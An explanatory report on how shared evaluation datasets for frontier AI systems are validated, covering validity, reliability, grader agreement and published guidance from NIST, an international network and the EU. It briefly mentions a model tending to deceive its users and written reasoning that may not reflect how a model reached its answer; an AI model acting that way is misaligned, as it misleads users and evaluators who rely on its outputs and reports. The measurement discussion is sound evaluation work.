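# Standards for Shared Evaluation Datasets for Frontier AI Systems

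## What a shared evaluation dataset is and what it means to validate one

A shared evaluation dataset is a set of test items that several organisations use to evaluate different artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The items may be exam questions, programming problems, or harmful requests that a system should refuse. Such datasets matter most for frontier AI systems, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with any tools and software around them. These systems can attempt almost any task that a person can put in writing, so nobody can test them on everything. Evaluators instead test them on a sample of tasks and draw broader conclusions from the results. Validating the dataset means collecting evidence for and against drawing those conclusions.

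Several groups depend on the results. Developers use scores to compare a new model with its rivals, to steer further training and to judge whether a product is ready for release. Outside evaluators often reuse datasets others have built. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises them to start by surveying public benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform. Benchmarks also matter to regulators. As Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by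 systemic risk. A developer whose model is in the higher class has more obligations.

A dataset can be shared without being published. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, NIST (2026) tests volunteers' models on data that the developers cannot see, and provides the metrics and scoring for all participants.

### From one item to a score

An item is one question or task, together with its reference answer or test of success. Here is a simple one: "A teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 14 pupils. How many pencils does she have left?" The reference answer is 6.

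The item resembles those in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. It separates the *phenomenon* of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the *task* (giving short answers to word problems) and the *metric* (an exact match with the reference answer).

To test a model on the pencil question, an evaluator puts the question in a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to write the final number on the last line. A running procedure specifies the model version, how much randomness there is in its choice of words, whether it has a calculator, and how many attempts it gets. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether the response succeeds. A short program can grade the pencil question, since it only has to check whether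 the last number is 6. Longer answers are harder to grade because two correct answers may share hardly any words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that they mean the same thing are models of the kind being tested.

The last part is the aggregate score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an average error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

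Here $D_e$ is the evaluation dataset, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its reference answer and $f(x_i)$ the model's response. With exact matching, $\ell$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right has an average error of 0.1, which is an accuracy of 90 per cent.

A benchmark is the dataset together with its scoring rule and the procedure for running it. If a model has an even chance of solving the pencil problem on any one attempt, giving it five independent attempts and counting the item as solved if any of them succeeds raises its chance to about 97 per cent, even though the model is no better. Two laboratories that run the same items under different procedures share a dataset, but their scores aren't comparable until someone accounts for the difference. Complete uniformity isn't always right, however. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,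 Evaluation and Science wants the scoring to stay the same for every model, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out the best each model can do.

### Validity and reliability

Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, an ability or tendency that a dataset is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Getting from the construct to the pencil question involves a series of choices, any of which can go wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists them: which capability to target, which task will represent it, how to adapt items for AI systems, and which metric to apply. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the resulting scores support claims about the construct.

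*Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores match or predict an outcome measured outside the dataset. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent and predictive validity. For the word problems, concurrent evidence might be agreement with the same models' scores on an established mathematics exam given at the same time. Predictive evidence might be that the scores predict how many mistakes a tutoring product built on each model later makes with real pupils.

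*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. The repetition can be a second run, a second grader or a second sample of items, and a score may be steady under one of these but not another. The field also uses the word for a property of the system under test rather than of the measurement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, deals with the reliability of AI agents.

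A dataset can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the grading program accepts only a bare numeral, but the prompt doesn't include this instruction. A model solves 950 of 1,000 word problems but adds units to 300 of its correct answers, writing "6 pencils" instead of "6", for example, so it scores 65 per cent. Every copy of the program would give the same answers the same marks each time, but 300 of the 350 lost marks are due to formatting rather than mathematics.

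Here the score partly reflects something irrelevant. The opposite fault is a gap in coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how a benchmark can repeatedly return the same score while covering too little of its construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a calculator-free exam, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows those questions contains no evidence about arithmetic with harder numbers. Rerunning the test would expose neither fault. Reliability is still necessary, because a score that varies a lot from run to run can't support much of a claim.

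### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

Salaudeen and colleagues think that whether a dataset is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. They cite the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This is the majority view in educational and psychological testing, but others locate validity in the instrument itself, for instance in a causal link between the construct and the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two positions as compatible, with the causal one defining validity and the inferential one describing how to establish it. The inferential account is more useful for anyone who has to decide what to do with a score.

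*Measurement to Meaning* sorts claims by what they are about. A *criterion* is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, can only be inferred from indirect signs. The evaluator then asks whether the claim is about the same thing that was measured and, if not, whether the inference from the measurement to the claim is direct or depends on a construct.

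The main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model scores well on it.

- One possible claim is that the model answers multiple-choice questions of this sort accurately. The claim concerns the very criterion that the dataset measures. The evidence it needs is that the questions cover the three subjects properly (*content validity*) and that the result holds up in other settings and formats where the claim is supposed to apply (*external validity*).
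- Another is that the model will do well in doctoral qualifying exams. That is a different criterion, so criterion validity carries the weight, and somebody has to compare GPQA scores with exam results.
- The most ambitious is that the model can reason scientifically. Now the object is a construct. The evaluator has to show that the items reflect the parts of scientific reasoning, that scores rise and fall with other measures of it (*convergent* evidence), and that they don't merely track something else, such as memorised facts (*discriminant* evidence).

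This last kind of evidence requires a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that such a theory mostly doesn't exist for AI systems, which leaves claims about "reasoning" weakly supported however good the questions are.

The scheme is attractive because it lets imperfect datasets support modest claims. GPQA, for example, may be good evidence about hard science questions even if it fails as a test of general reasoning. But the line between a criterion and a construct is less firm than it looks. The paper treats "general scientific question-answering" as a criterion, although someone must first decide which questions count as scientific and in what proportions to include them, and those decisions closely resemble defining a construct. The framework also includes *consequential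 validity*, which concerns the effects of using the scores, such as a firm replacing staff with a system whose exam results it has misread.

### From passed items to results in use

Most people who consult a benchmark want to know what will happen when somebody uses the system. Predicting that from the model's results on the benchmark takes several inferences, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

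| Inference | Claim at the end of it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From these items to others made in the same way | "It would score about the same on fresh items" | Items that the model has not met in training; a known sampling rule; enough items |
| From such items to a kind of task | "It can do this kind of task" | Results in other formats and on other datasets; expert judgement of coverage; convergent and discriminant evidence if the claim names a construct |
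| From the task to use | "This will happen in use" | Outcomes from the complete product, with its tools and users, on real cases |
| From use to a decision | "We should release it" or "we should buy it" | The cost of errors, the alternatives, and a judgement about acceptable risk |

Statisticians understand the first inference best. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. If these hold, an accuracy of 90 per cent on 1,000 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, just under one percentage point, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 88 to 92. With 100 items, the interval runs from about 84 to 96. A larger dataset does not help if the model has already trained on the items, because the data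 are then not independent of the model. Nobody can directly test whether the items are independent draws from a single distribution. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses generalized linear mixed models to make the same inference and to estimate how difficult each item is.

An evaluator needs both data and argument to generalize from the items to the kind of task they are meant to represent. Scores on other datasets show whether the result holds when the format changes. But they can't settle whether short word problems capture what people mean by mathematical reasoning, because that depends partly on what the term means.

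The inference to use is where separate studies usually have to meet, and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why they often don't. His principle is

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

or in words: good evidence for each of two inferences isn't yet good evidence for making one after the other. For two studies to join up, the end of one must match the start of the next in the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

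His hypothetical example comes from legal research. A model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Neither figure measures how often drafts leave out a controlling case. If the product omits one on 20 per cent of requests, and the lawyers run no search of their own, a fifth of the finished memos contain a serious defect even though both figures are accurate.

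Matching the studies perfectly may still not be enough. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft (defective or not) and $Z$ the state of the memo after a lawyer's review. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of review that pools drafts from all systems estimates $P(Z \mid D)$. The formula requires $P(Z \mid D, B)$, which differs if better systems make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose a low-scoring system produces defective drafts 40 per cent of the time, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of those defects. A high-scoring system produces defective drafts only 10 per cent of the time, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them. Over equal numbers of drafts, the pooled catch rate is 90 per cent. Applying that rate to both systems predicts defects in 4 per cent of the low scorer's memos and 1 per cent of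 the high scorer's. The true figures are 2 and 3 per cent, so the system with the better benchmark score has more defective memos after review.

A firm can avoid all this by sampling its own requests and counting the defects in its own finished memos. Reynolds calls this *replacement* and thinks it is often the better course. It gives the firm the information it needs, but it doesn't validate the benchmark. A study of one fixed system yields only one benchmark score, which isn't enough to show whether scores predict anything. Validation would require running several systems on the same requests.

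### Accepting an item, a grader, a dataset or a model

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that an item, a grader or a dataset must meet before anyone uses its results. Items, graders and datasets have different criteria because each can fail separately.

For the pencil item, a reviewer would ask whether the question has exactly one right answer, whether that answer is 6, and whether a careful reader could interpret the wording differently. The grader needs a separate check against human judgement on a representative sample of responses, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for automated scoring. Passing this check on numerals is no evidence that a program can grade written proofs. A dataset with a thousand sound items and a sound grader may still be poor if every item is about pencils in boxes, if the items are all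 so easy that the best systems get nearly everything right, or if the models under test have seen them in training.

Validating a dataset is different from accepting a model, which means comparing the model's score with a pass mark, say 90 per cent. The right mark depends on how serious an error would be, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context. A model's result is also no evidence that the dataset is sound. Suppose 120 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 88 per cent and fails, while one that scores 95 per cent passes but must have reproduced at least 70 of the wrong answers.

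## What published standards and guidance require

The main published guidance on choosing shared datasets for frontier AI systems consists of two NIST drafts, a guide by an international network of government institutes, an appendix to an EU code of practice, and a series of standards on AI testing from the international bodies ISO and IEC. These texts mostly agree that an evaluator should decide what to measure, check that the dataset measures it, test the grader and report the uncertainty. They mostly let the evaluator decide how good a dataset has to be.

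### The texts and their legal force

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or CAISI before its renaming in 2026) is the part of NIST that works with developers to test frontier models. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) and took comments until the end of March. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft has nine practices: two on objectives and the choice of benchmarks, four on running the evaluation, and three on analysis and reporting. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suited to tasks that are subjective or have a person in the loop.

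In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) published a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide builds on the NIST draft and still cites the January version. It has no legal force either. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, that use datasets made by someone else.

The other NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also known as AI 200-2, is much broader and applies to almost any kind of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the comment period closed on 6 October. In four stages, an organisation designs its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026),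 from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. An organisation that follows the framework therefore chooses its own datasets.

Only the EU text is directly tied to a legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter covers model evaluations, which, in the Network's summary, must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test, and reproducibility means that other people can obtain it again. The appendix also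 covers how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities and when a developer needs independent evaluators. It is one of the least specific texts on datasets, and leaves developers to work out which ones would meet these demands.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing in general. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. At that time ISO and IEC were also preparing parts on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and on generative systems that answer text prompts with text. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. NIST has been working on a "zero draft" on AI testing, outlined in 2025, that it intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

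### Checks before an evaluator uses a dataset

Under Practice 1.1 of AI 800-2, evaluators write down the construct they want to measure and how they will use the measurements. Under Practice 1.2, they document what each candidate benchmark measures and whether it matches the goal directly or is only a proxy.

The Network adds that evaluators should define the construct precisely, state which aspects they are leaving out, and measure any components separately. They should then record what each benchmark is claimed to measure and how accurate that claim is, based on how its developers built and validated the benchmark and how others have used it. A benchmark may measure the construct directly, be conceptually related to it, or predict an outcome of interest.

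The distinction affects what the evaluator has to show. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help an attacker break into an electricity company's network. Multiple-choice questions about network security measure that ability only indirectly. To use them, the evaluator must argue from threat models and expert knowledge that people who lack the knowledge being tested could not carry out the attack. Realistic intrusion exercises measure the ability more directly, but the main worry is then coverage, since the exercises may all involve the same kind of network or the same weak defences.

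The Network also recommends that people read some of the items. The items should be neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish the models being compared, and varied enough that the result doesn't depend on a quirk common to all the items. A power analysis, which estimates how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size, shows whether the dataset is large enough. Human scores help readers interpret model scores, because 10 per cent may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, but the human baseline must also be statistically sound. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that models have trained on them.

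Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to automate grading. The Network is concerned that automation favours constructs that a machine can easily score over the one the evaluator cares about. If a language model does the grading, evaluators may use several graders and measure how far they agree, in addition to checking the model's marks against human judgement. The guide doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

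Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. If they do this on the items used for the final score, that score will overstate the model's performance. The Network therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

Under this split, a small benchmark of 200 items would have only 40 to 60 left for the reported score. At 80 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend 10 to 12 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish most competing models. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share, so evaluators can set aside a smaller share of a very large dataset for tuning. With a small dataset, they may have to tune on a different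 one or do less tuning.

NIST's draft goes further on analysis than the Network's guide. Practice 3.1 concerns uncertainty. Princeton University's comment lists the draft's two sources of variation as repeated attempts at the same item and the choice of items. Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. Practice 3.3 is to qualify claims so that readers don't conclude more from a result than the benchmark can support.

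### What the Network's guide leaves uncovered

The Network's guide covers only the stage between building an evaluation and interpreting its results. It does not explain how to write the items, establish the reference answers, find experts to check them or decide which items to discard. It also does not explain how to judge whether a score of, say, 72 per cent is reassuring or alarming.

The first omission means that evaluators inherit the builder's mistakes. They should judge a benchmark's claims from the available information about how it was made, but the guide can't require the builder to provide any. Princeton University researchers used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, to test whether AI agents could tell which tasks they would get right, and found that some of its grading was wrong. When the answer key marked a solved task as failed, an agent that had been confident about it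 looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case. A third party could follow every step of the Network's protocol on the original tasks and still reach the wrong conclusion about the agents.

Because the guidance omits interpretation, an evaluator has a score and a confidence interval but no method for turning them into a decision. NIST's Practice 3.3 helps to keep claims modest but doesn't explain how to act on them. People outside AI laboratories already use evaluation results to make decisions. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small organisation that works on credentials for AI agents, names two insurers, Armilla AI and Relm Insurance, that use evaluation data to price liability cover. Underwriters need to know what a confidence interval implies for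 a premium, which a guide for technical staff doesn't explain.

The Network also excludes several kinds of evaluation that matter particularly for frontier systems. It leaves out evaluations of agents, which take many steps and use tools, although it thinks many of its practices apply to them and points to more detailed guidance elsewhere. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, assessments of professional-level skills, uplift studies, open-world evaluations, and measurements of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, the guide covers whether a model can write a deceptive message, but not whether it tends to deceive its users.

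Advice on procedure may also help little if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups describe a trial of the NIST draft. NFHA used it to test whether language models steered homebuyers towards different houses according to race. It concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes came at the start, in defining what to measure and why, and that without guidance on discrimination even a well-run evaluation could miss the harm. It also found that automated scoring missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which staff caught only by checking the raw data by hand. The trial covers one organisation and one use, and the letter gives few details. But it supports the Network's advice to read items and transcripts, and suggests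 that "define the objective" needs more content in fields where the law already specifies certain harms.

### How two older fields accept a test

Toxicologists face a similar problem when someone proposes a new test for whether a chemical is dangerous. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set out how to validate such tests in its Guidance Document 34 (2005). Validating a test means establishing its reliability and relevance for a defined purpose. A test is relevant if it usefully measures or predicts the biological effect of interest.

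The method's developer explains its scientific basis and writes a detailed protocol. One laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same results, and then other laboratories try it, usually on coded samples so that staff don't know which chemical they have. The chemicals' hazards are already known from animal or human data, so the organisers can count how often the new method classifies them correctly. Independent experts review all the data. Governments have a strong reason to insist on this process because, under an OECD agreement, member countries accept one another's safety data if laboratories produced them with approved test methods and under good laboratory practice. A bad test in one country would therefore affect safety decisions in the others.

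Guidance Document 34 leaves pass marks to performance standards for particular types of test. One such test applies a chemical to human skin tissue grown in the laboratory and classifies the chemical as an irritant if no more than half of the cells are still alive afterwards. A company with a similar test must try it on 20 reference chemicals. Repeated runs in one laboratory must agree on at least 90 per cent of the classifications, and different laboratories on at least 80 per cent. The test must also correctly identify at least 80 per cent of the irritants and 70 per cent of the non-irritants.

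The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, requires evidence for each intended interpretation of a score. That evidence can come from the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, the relations among the items, the relations between scores and other variables, and the consequences of using the test. Testers must report how precise their scores are and explain how they set any pass mark. The *Standards* prescribe no minimum reliability and warn against using a checklist to decide whether a test is acceptable.

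Some of these steps have close counterparts in guidance on AI datasets, and others have hardly any.

| Step in the older fields | Nearest counterpart for AI datasets | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and the reasoning behind the test (both) | Define the objective and construct before choosing a dataset | Close |
| Write a detailed protocol (both) | Version the code; record the model, prompts and settings | Close |
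| Repeat the test within one laboratory (OECD) | Run each item several times | Partial: repeats capture the model's randomness, but not the effect of a new setup |
| Repeat it in other laboratories on coded samples (OECD) | Compare results with those the developer or others have published | Weak: there is no joint blind trial |
| Compare results with reference data (OECD) | Human baselines; results on similar benchmarks | Weak: there are no reference models whose ability is already known |
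| Study how people arrive at their answers (*Standards*) | Read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs | Fairly close, though a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer |
| Examine how items relate to one another (*Standards*) | Statistical models such as those in NIST AI 800-3 | Available, but not among the Network's validation steps |
| Justify any pass mark (*Standards*) | None in the Network's guide, which excludes interpretation | Missing |

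The comparison between laboratories is probably the most useful step to borrow. The closest step in the Network's guide is a check for faulty setups that make models perform badly. Evaluators compare results on their exploratory items with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. But the exploratory set may contain only five items. Suppose a developer reports 90 per cent accuracy and a misconfigured server has reduced it to 70 per cent. The model would still have about a 53 per cent chance of answering at least four of the five items correctly, so the check would miss the fault about half the time. An OECD-style trial would instead give several laboratories the same model and protocol, then measure how much their scores differed.

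Reference data are harder to apply to AI evaluation. A toxicologist can pick chemicals that are known to burn skin, but nobody has a set of models whose scientific reasoning is known independently of benchmarks. It may be possible to make such models for narrower constructs. A laboratory could train one model on a body of specialist knowledge, withhold that knowledge from another, and check whether the dataset distinguishes them. This would show that the dataset detects this particular difference, but not that it measures expertise.

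### The dispute over fixed thresholds

The Network's guide contains no numerical acceptance criterion for an item, a grader or a dataset. Its only figures of this kind are rough shares for splitting up the items. NIST's nine practices, as Smith and the public comments describe them, do not include a numerical criterion either. Appendix 3 of the EU Code names properties that an evaluation must have but does not quantify them. The software-testing standards on which ISO/IEC 42119-2 builds require testers to write their own completion criteria into the test plan. Similarly, the TEVV-Athlon framework has each organisation design an assessment around its own objectives.

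Some commenters on the NIST draft want something firmer. The Box Commons argues that certification can't tolerate the ambiguity that an internal evaluation can. It says a certifier deciding whether to credential an agent needs defined pass and fail thresholds, independent evaluators, a record of who has handled the evidence, and results that hold up when somebody tries to game them. Princeton University researchers make a related argument from safety engineering, where an aircraft system must meet reliability targets before it enters service, with stricter targets for failures that have worse consequences. In more than 500 runs across 14 frontier models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability had improved only marginally. A developer that looks only at accuracy could easily miss this, and a reliability threshold would make it harder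 to overlook.

Sharing a dataset is a further reason to fix how much expert agreement an item needs to be kept. Suppose one laboratory drops every item on which fewer than 90 per cent of experts agree, and another sets the threshold at 70 per cent. The second keeps more ambiguous questions, so the same model will probably score lower there, even though both laboratories nominally use the same dataset. Without a fixed rule, an evaluator can also choose the threshold after seeing which one gives the more convenient result. The Network's glossary calls preregistration good practice, meaning that evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start on the model. Preregistration prevents evaluators from choosing the threshold after seeing the results, but two laboratories can still preregister different thresholds.

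The main argument against fixed thresholds is that AI systems are used for different purposes. Princeton University's comment gives the example of an agent with 90 per cent accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone. NFHA wants binding requirements, including separate results for each group protected by civil rights law, but it does not propose a numerical threshold. It proposes tiers, with stricter standards for housing, lending, employment, healthcare and other fields where mistakes do serious harm.

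AI systems also change quickly, and this can make a sensible threshold obsolete. Suppose a rule accepts any dataset in which no more than 5 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, and a correct response never matches a wrong reference answer. If a model's true error rate is $e$, its measured error rate is

$$0.95e + 0.05.$$

For a model that gets 40 per cent of questions wrong, the measured rate is 43 per cent, a negligible difference. For a later model that gets 1 per cent wrong, the measured rate is about 6 per cent, six times the true figure. The unchanged dataset still satisfies the rule, but it is no longer fit for measuring how often the best systems fail. The Box Commons criticises NIST's draft for treating evaluation as a one-time event and calls for guidance on when to repeat it. That criticism is about the systems being tested, but datasets need re-examination for the same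 reason.

Thresholds can also distort behaviour. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance professionals, highlights a passage in the TEVV-Athlon draft on Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can become less useful once people treat it as a target. Developers who optimise a system for a benchmark may raise its score without improving its performance in use. In the publication's view, a passing score can therefore create false confidence. This objection applies more strongly to pass marks for AI systems than to acceptance criteria for datasets, though dataset builders could respond to targets in the same way. If a rule required 90 per cent agreement among experts, for example, they could meet it most easily by dropping the difficult questions.

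Minimum requirements are also hard to set because the science of measurement is unsettled. NIST still lists how evaluators can develop construct validity among its open problems. Business groups favour flexibility too. In 2025 comments on the outline for NIST's testing standard, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that voluntary standards leave room for rapid technological change.

These comments are a poor guide to how opinion is divided. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the responses to AI 800-2, so the public ones are mostly those that respondents chose to post. Nearly all the commenters who ask for thresholds want them for AI systems. Whether datasets should meet fixed standards has received much less attention, although any threshold for a system depends on the answer.

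The OECD's approach seems to answer most of the objections. It leaves numbers out of its general guidance and sets them in performance standards, each covering one kind of test with one purpose. An equivalent for evaluation datasets would set criteria for a named dataset and a stated use, such as ranking models with error rates above 20 per cent, and would specify a date or score at which somebody must review the criteria. Everyone using the dataset for that purpose would apply the same criteria, and other uses would need their own. Weak construct validity would remain a problem, because the numbers could cover only what evaluators can measure, such as wrong answers, disagreement between graders and differences between laboratories.

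The US government already has a process for setting one threshold, though it applies to models rather than datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, under which national security agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The government can ask developers of models above the classified threshold for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, with no outside validation. Keeping the benchmark items secret makes sense because publishing them would let developers train on them and might help attackers, but secrecy also prevents outside experts from catching a badly chosen threshold or a faulty item. The Federation proposes using federally funded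 research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

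## Agreement among experts and graders

The Network advises evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgement on a sample of responses, but doesn't specify how people should reach that judgement or how closely the grader must match it. Both questions are easy to settle when a task has one correct answer, such as the number 6, but harder when many answers could be valid, as with a plan for a laboratory experiment. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe how hard it is to write such open-ended questions and grade them automatically. The experts who set the standard may also disagree about what counts as a good answer.

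### From expert marks to a tested grader

Evaluators usually start with a rubric, a list of scoring criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Two or more experts apply it to the same responses without seeing each other's marks. When they disagree, they discuss the response or ask another expert to decide. The automated grader then marks the same responses, and the evaluators measure how often its marks differ from the experts' final marks.

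Adjudication leaves only one mark per criterion, which hides any disagreement among the experts, so evaluators have to measure that disagreement beforehand. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians disagreed on 24 per cent of 911 criteria.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful validation of its automated grader, using three random items for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics judged the responses without seeing one another's marks or the automated grader's, and a fourth settled disagreements. But every response came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A grader may be less accurate on responses written in another model's style, so a dataset that many organisations share needs a validation sample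 drawn from several developers' models.

People who apply the same faulty rubric tend to agree, even when blinded. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, therefore had three trained annotators write their own rubrics for a subset of business-school questions. The annotators graded the responses before seeing any automated rubric or score, so comparing their scores with the automated ones tests the automated rubric as well as the grader.

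Disagreement between grader and experts is often a reason to revise the rubric. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a case from AISI's tests of models from late 2024. The models had to explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. A language model scored each answer ten times on a rubric from 0 to 10, and AISI took the median. Plans that scored 5 or more counted as feasible, and 86 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview did so.

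Experts then regraded a small sample of the answers that the grader had called feasible, and marked down more than 70 per cent of them. A common reason was that the rubric required answers to name the specific vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the grader often accepted a generic vector. Taking the median of ten runs could not fix this, because it reduces random variation but not consistent leniency. AISI could drop the requirement, if the experts decided that it didn't matter, or state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong.

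After revising the grader, evaluators need to test it again on fresh responses. If they reuse the old ones, they will mostly learn that they have fixed the known errors. The fresh set should include responses from newer models because, as Pencharz and colleagues found, such errors tend to appear when models start giving more detailed answers. Their grader's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores only after several rounds of changes, and little of that work carried over to other tasks.

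AISI's check was also limited to answers that the grader had passed, so the experts could find false passes but not false failures. False failures are a known risk, because the grader gives a low score to any valid method that the rubric's writers didn't think of. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure with a similar limit for an AI system that screens test questions. In a human study of 200 scientific events, the system's precision was 86 to 97 per cent, depending on the question format. Precision covers only the questions that the system kept, so it doesn't measure how many good questions were thrown out.

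### Agreement on pass-or-fail marks

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same mark. It is easy to understand and shows how often switching graders would change the result. But two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

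$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a\,b + (1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of responses that the two graders pass. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It suits two graders who assign every response to one of a few unordered categories. A weighted version counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 responses. Kappa depends on how many each of them passes.

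| | Each passes 90 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the response | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on failures | 50% | 90% |

The last row, agreement on failures, explains the difference. It is twice the number of responses that both graders fail, divided by the total number of fail marks they give. When each grader fails only 10 responses, they have 5 of those in common, so each passes half of the responses the other fails. A grader that passes everything would also agree on 90 responses with a human who passes 90, but its kappa would be 0.

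Many datasets for frontier systems are lopsided in this way. Nearly all responses may pass because the dataset is almost saturated, or because the models refuse nearly every harmful request. If 1 per cent of responses are real failures, a random validation sample of 100 contains one on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Percent agreement on such a sample will be high even if the grader cannot recognise a failure.

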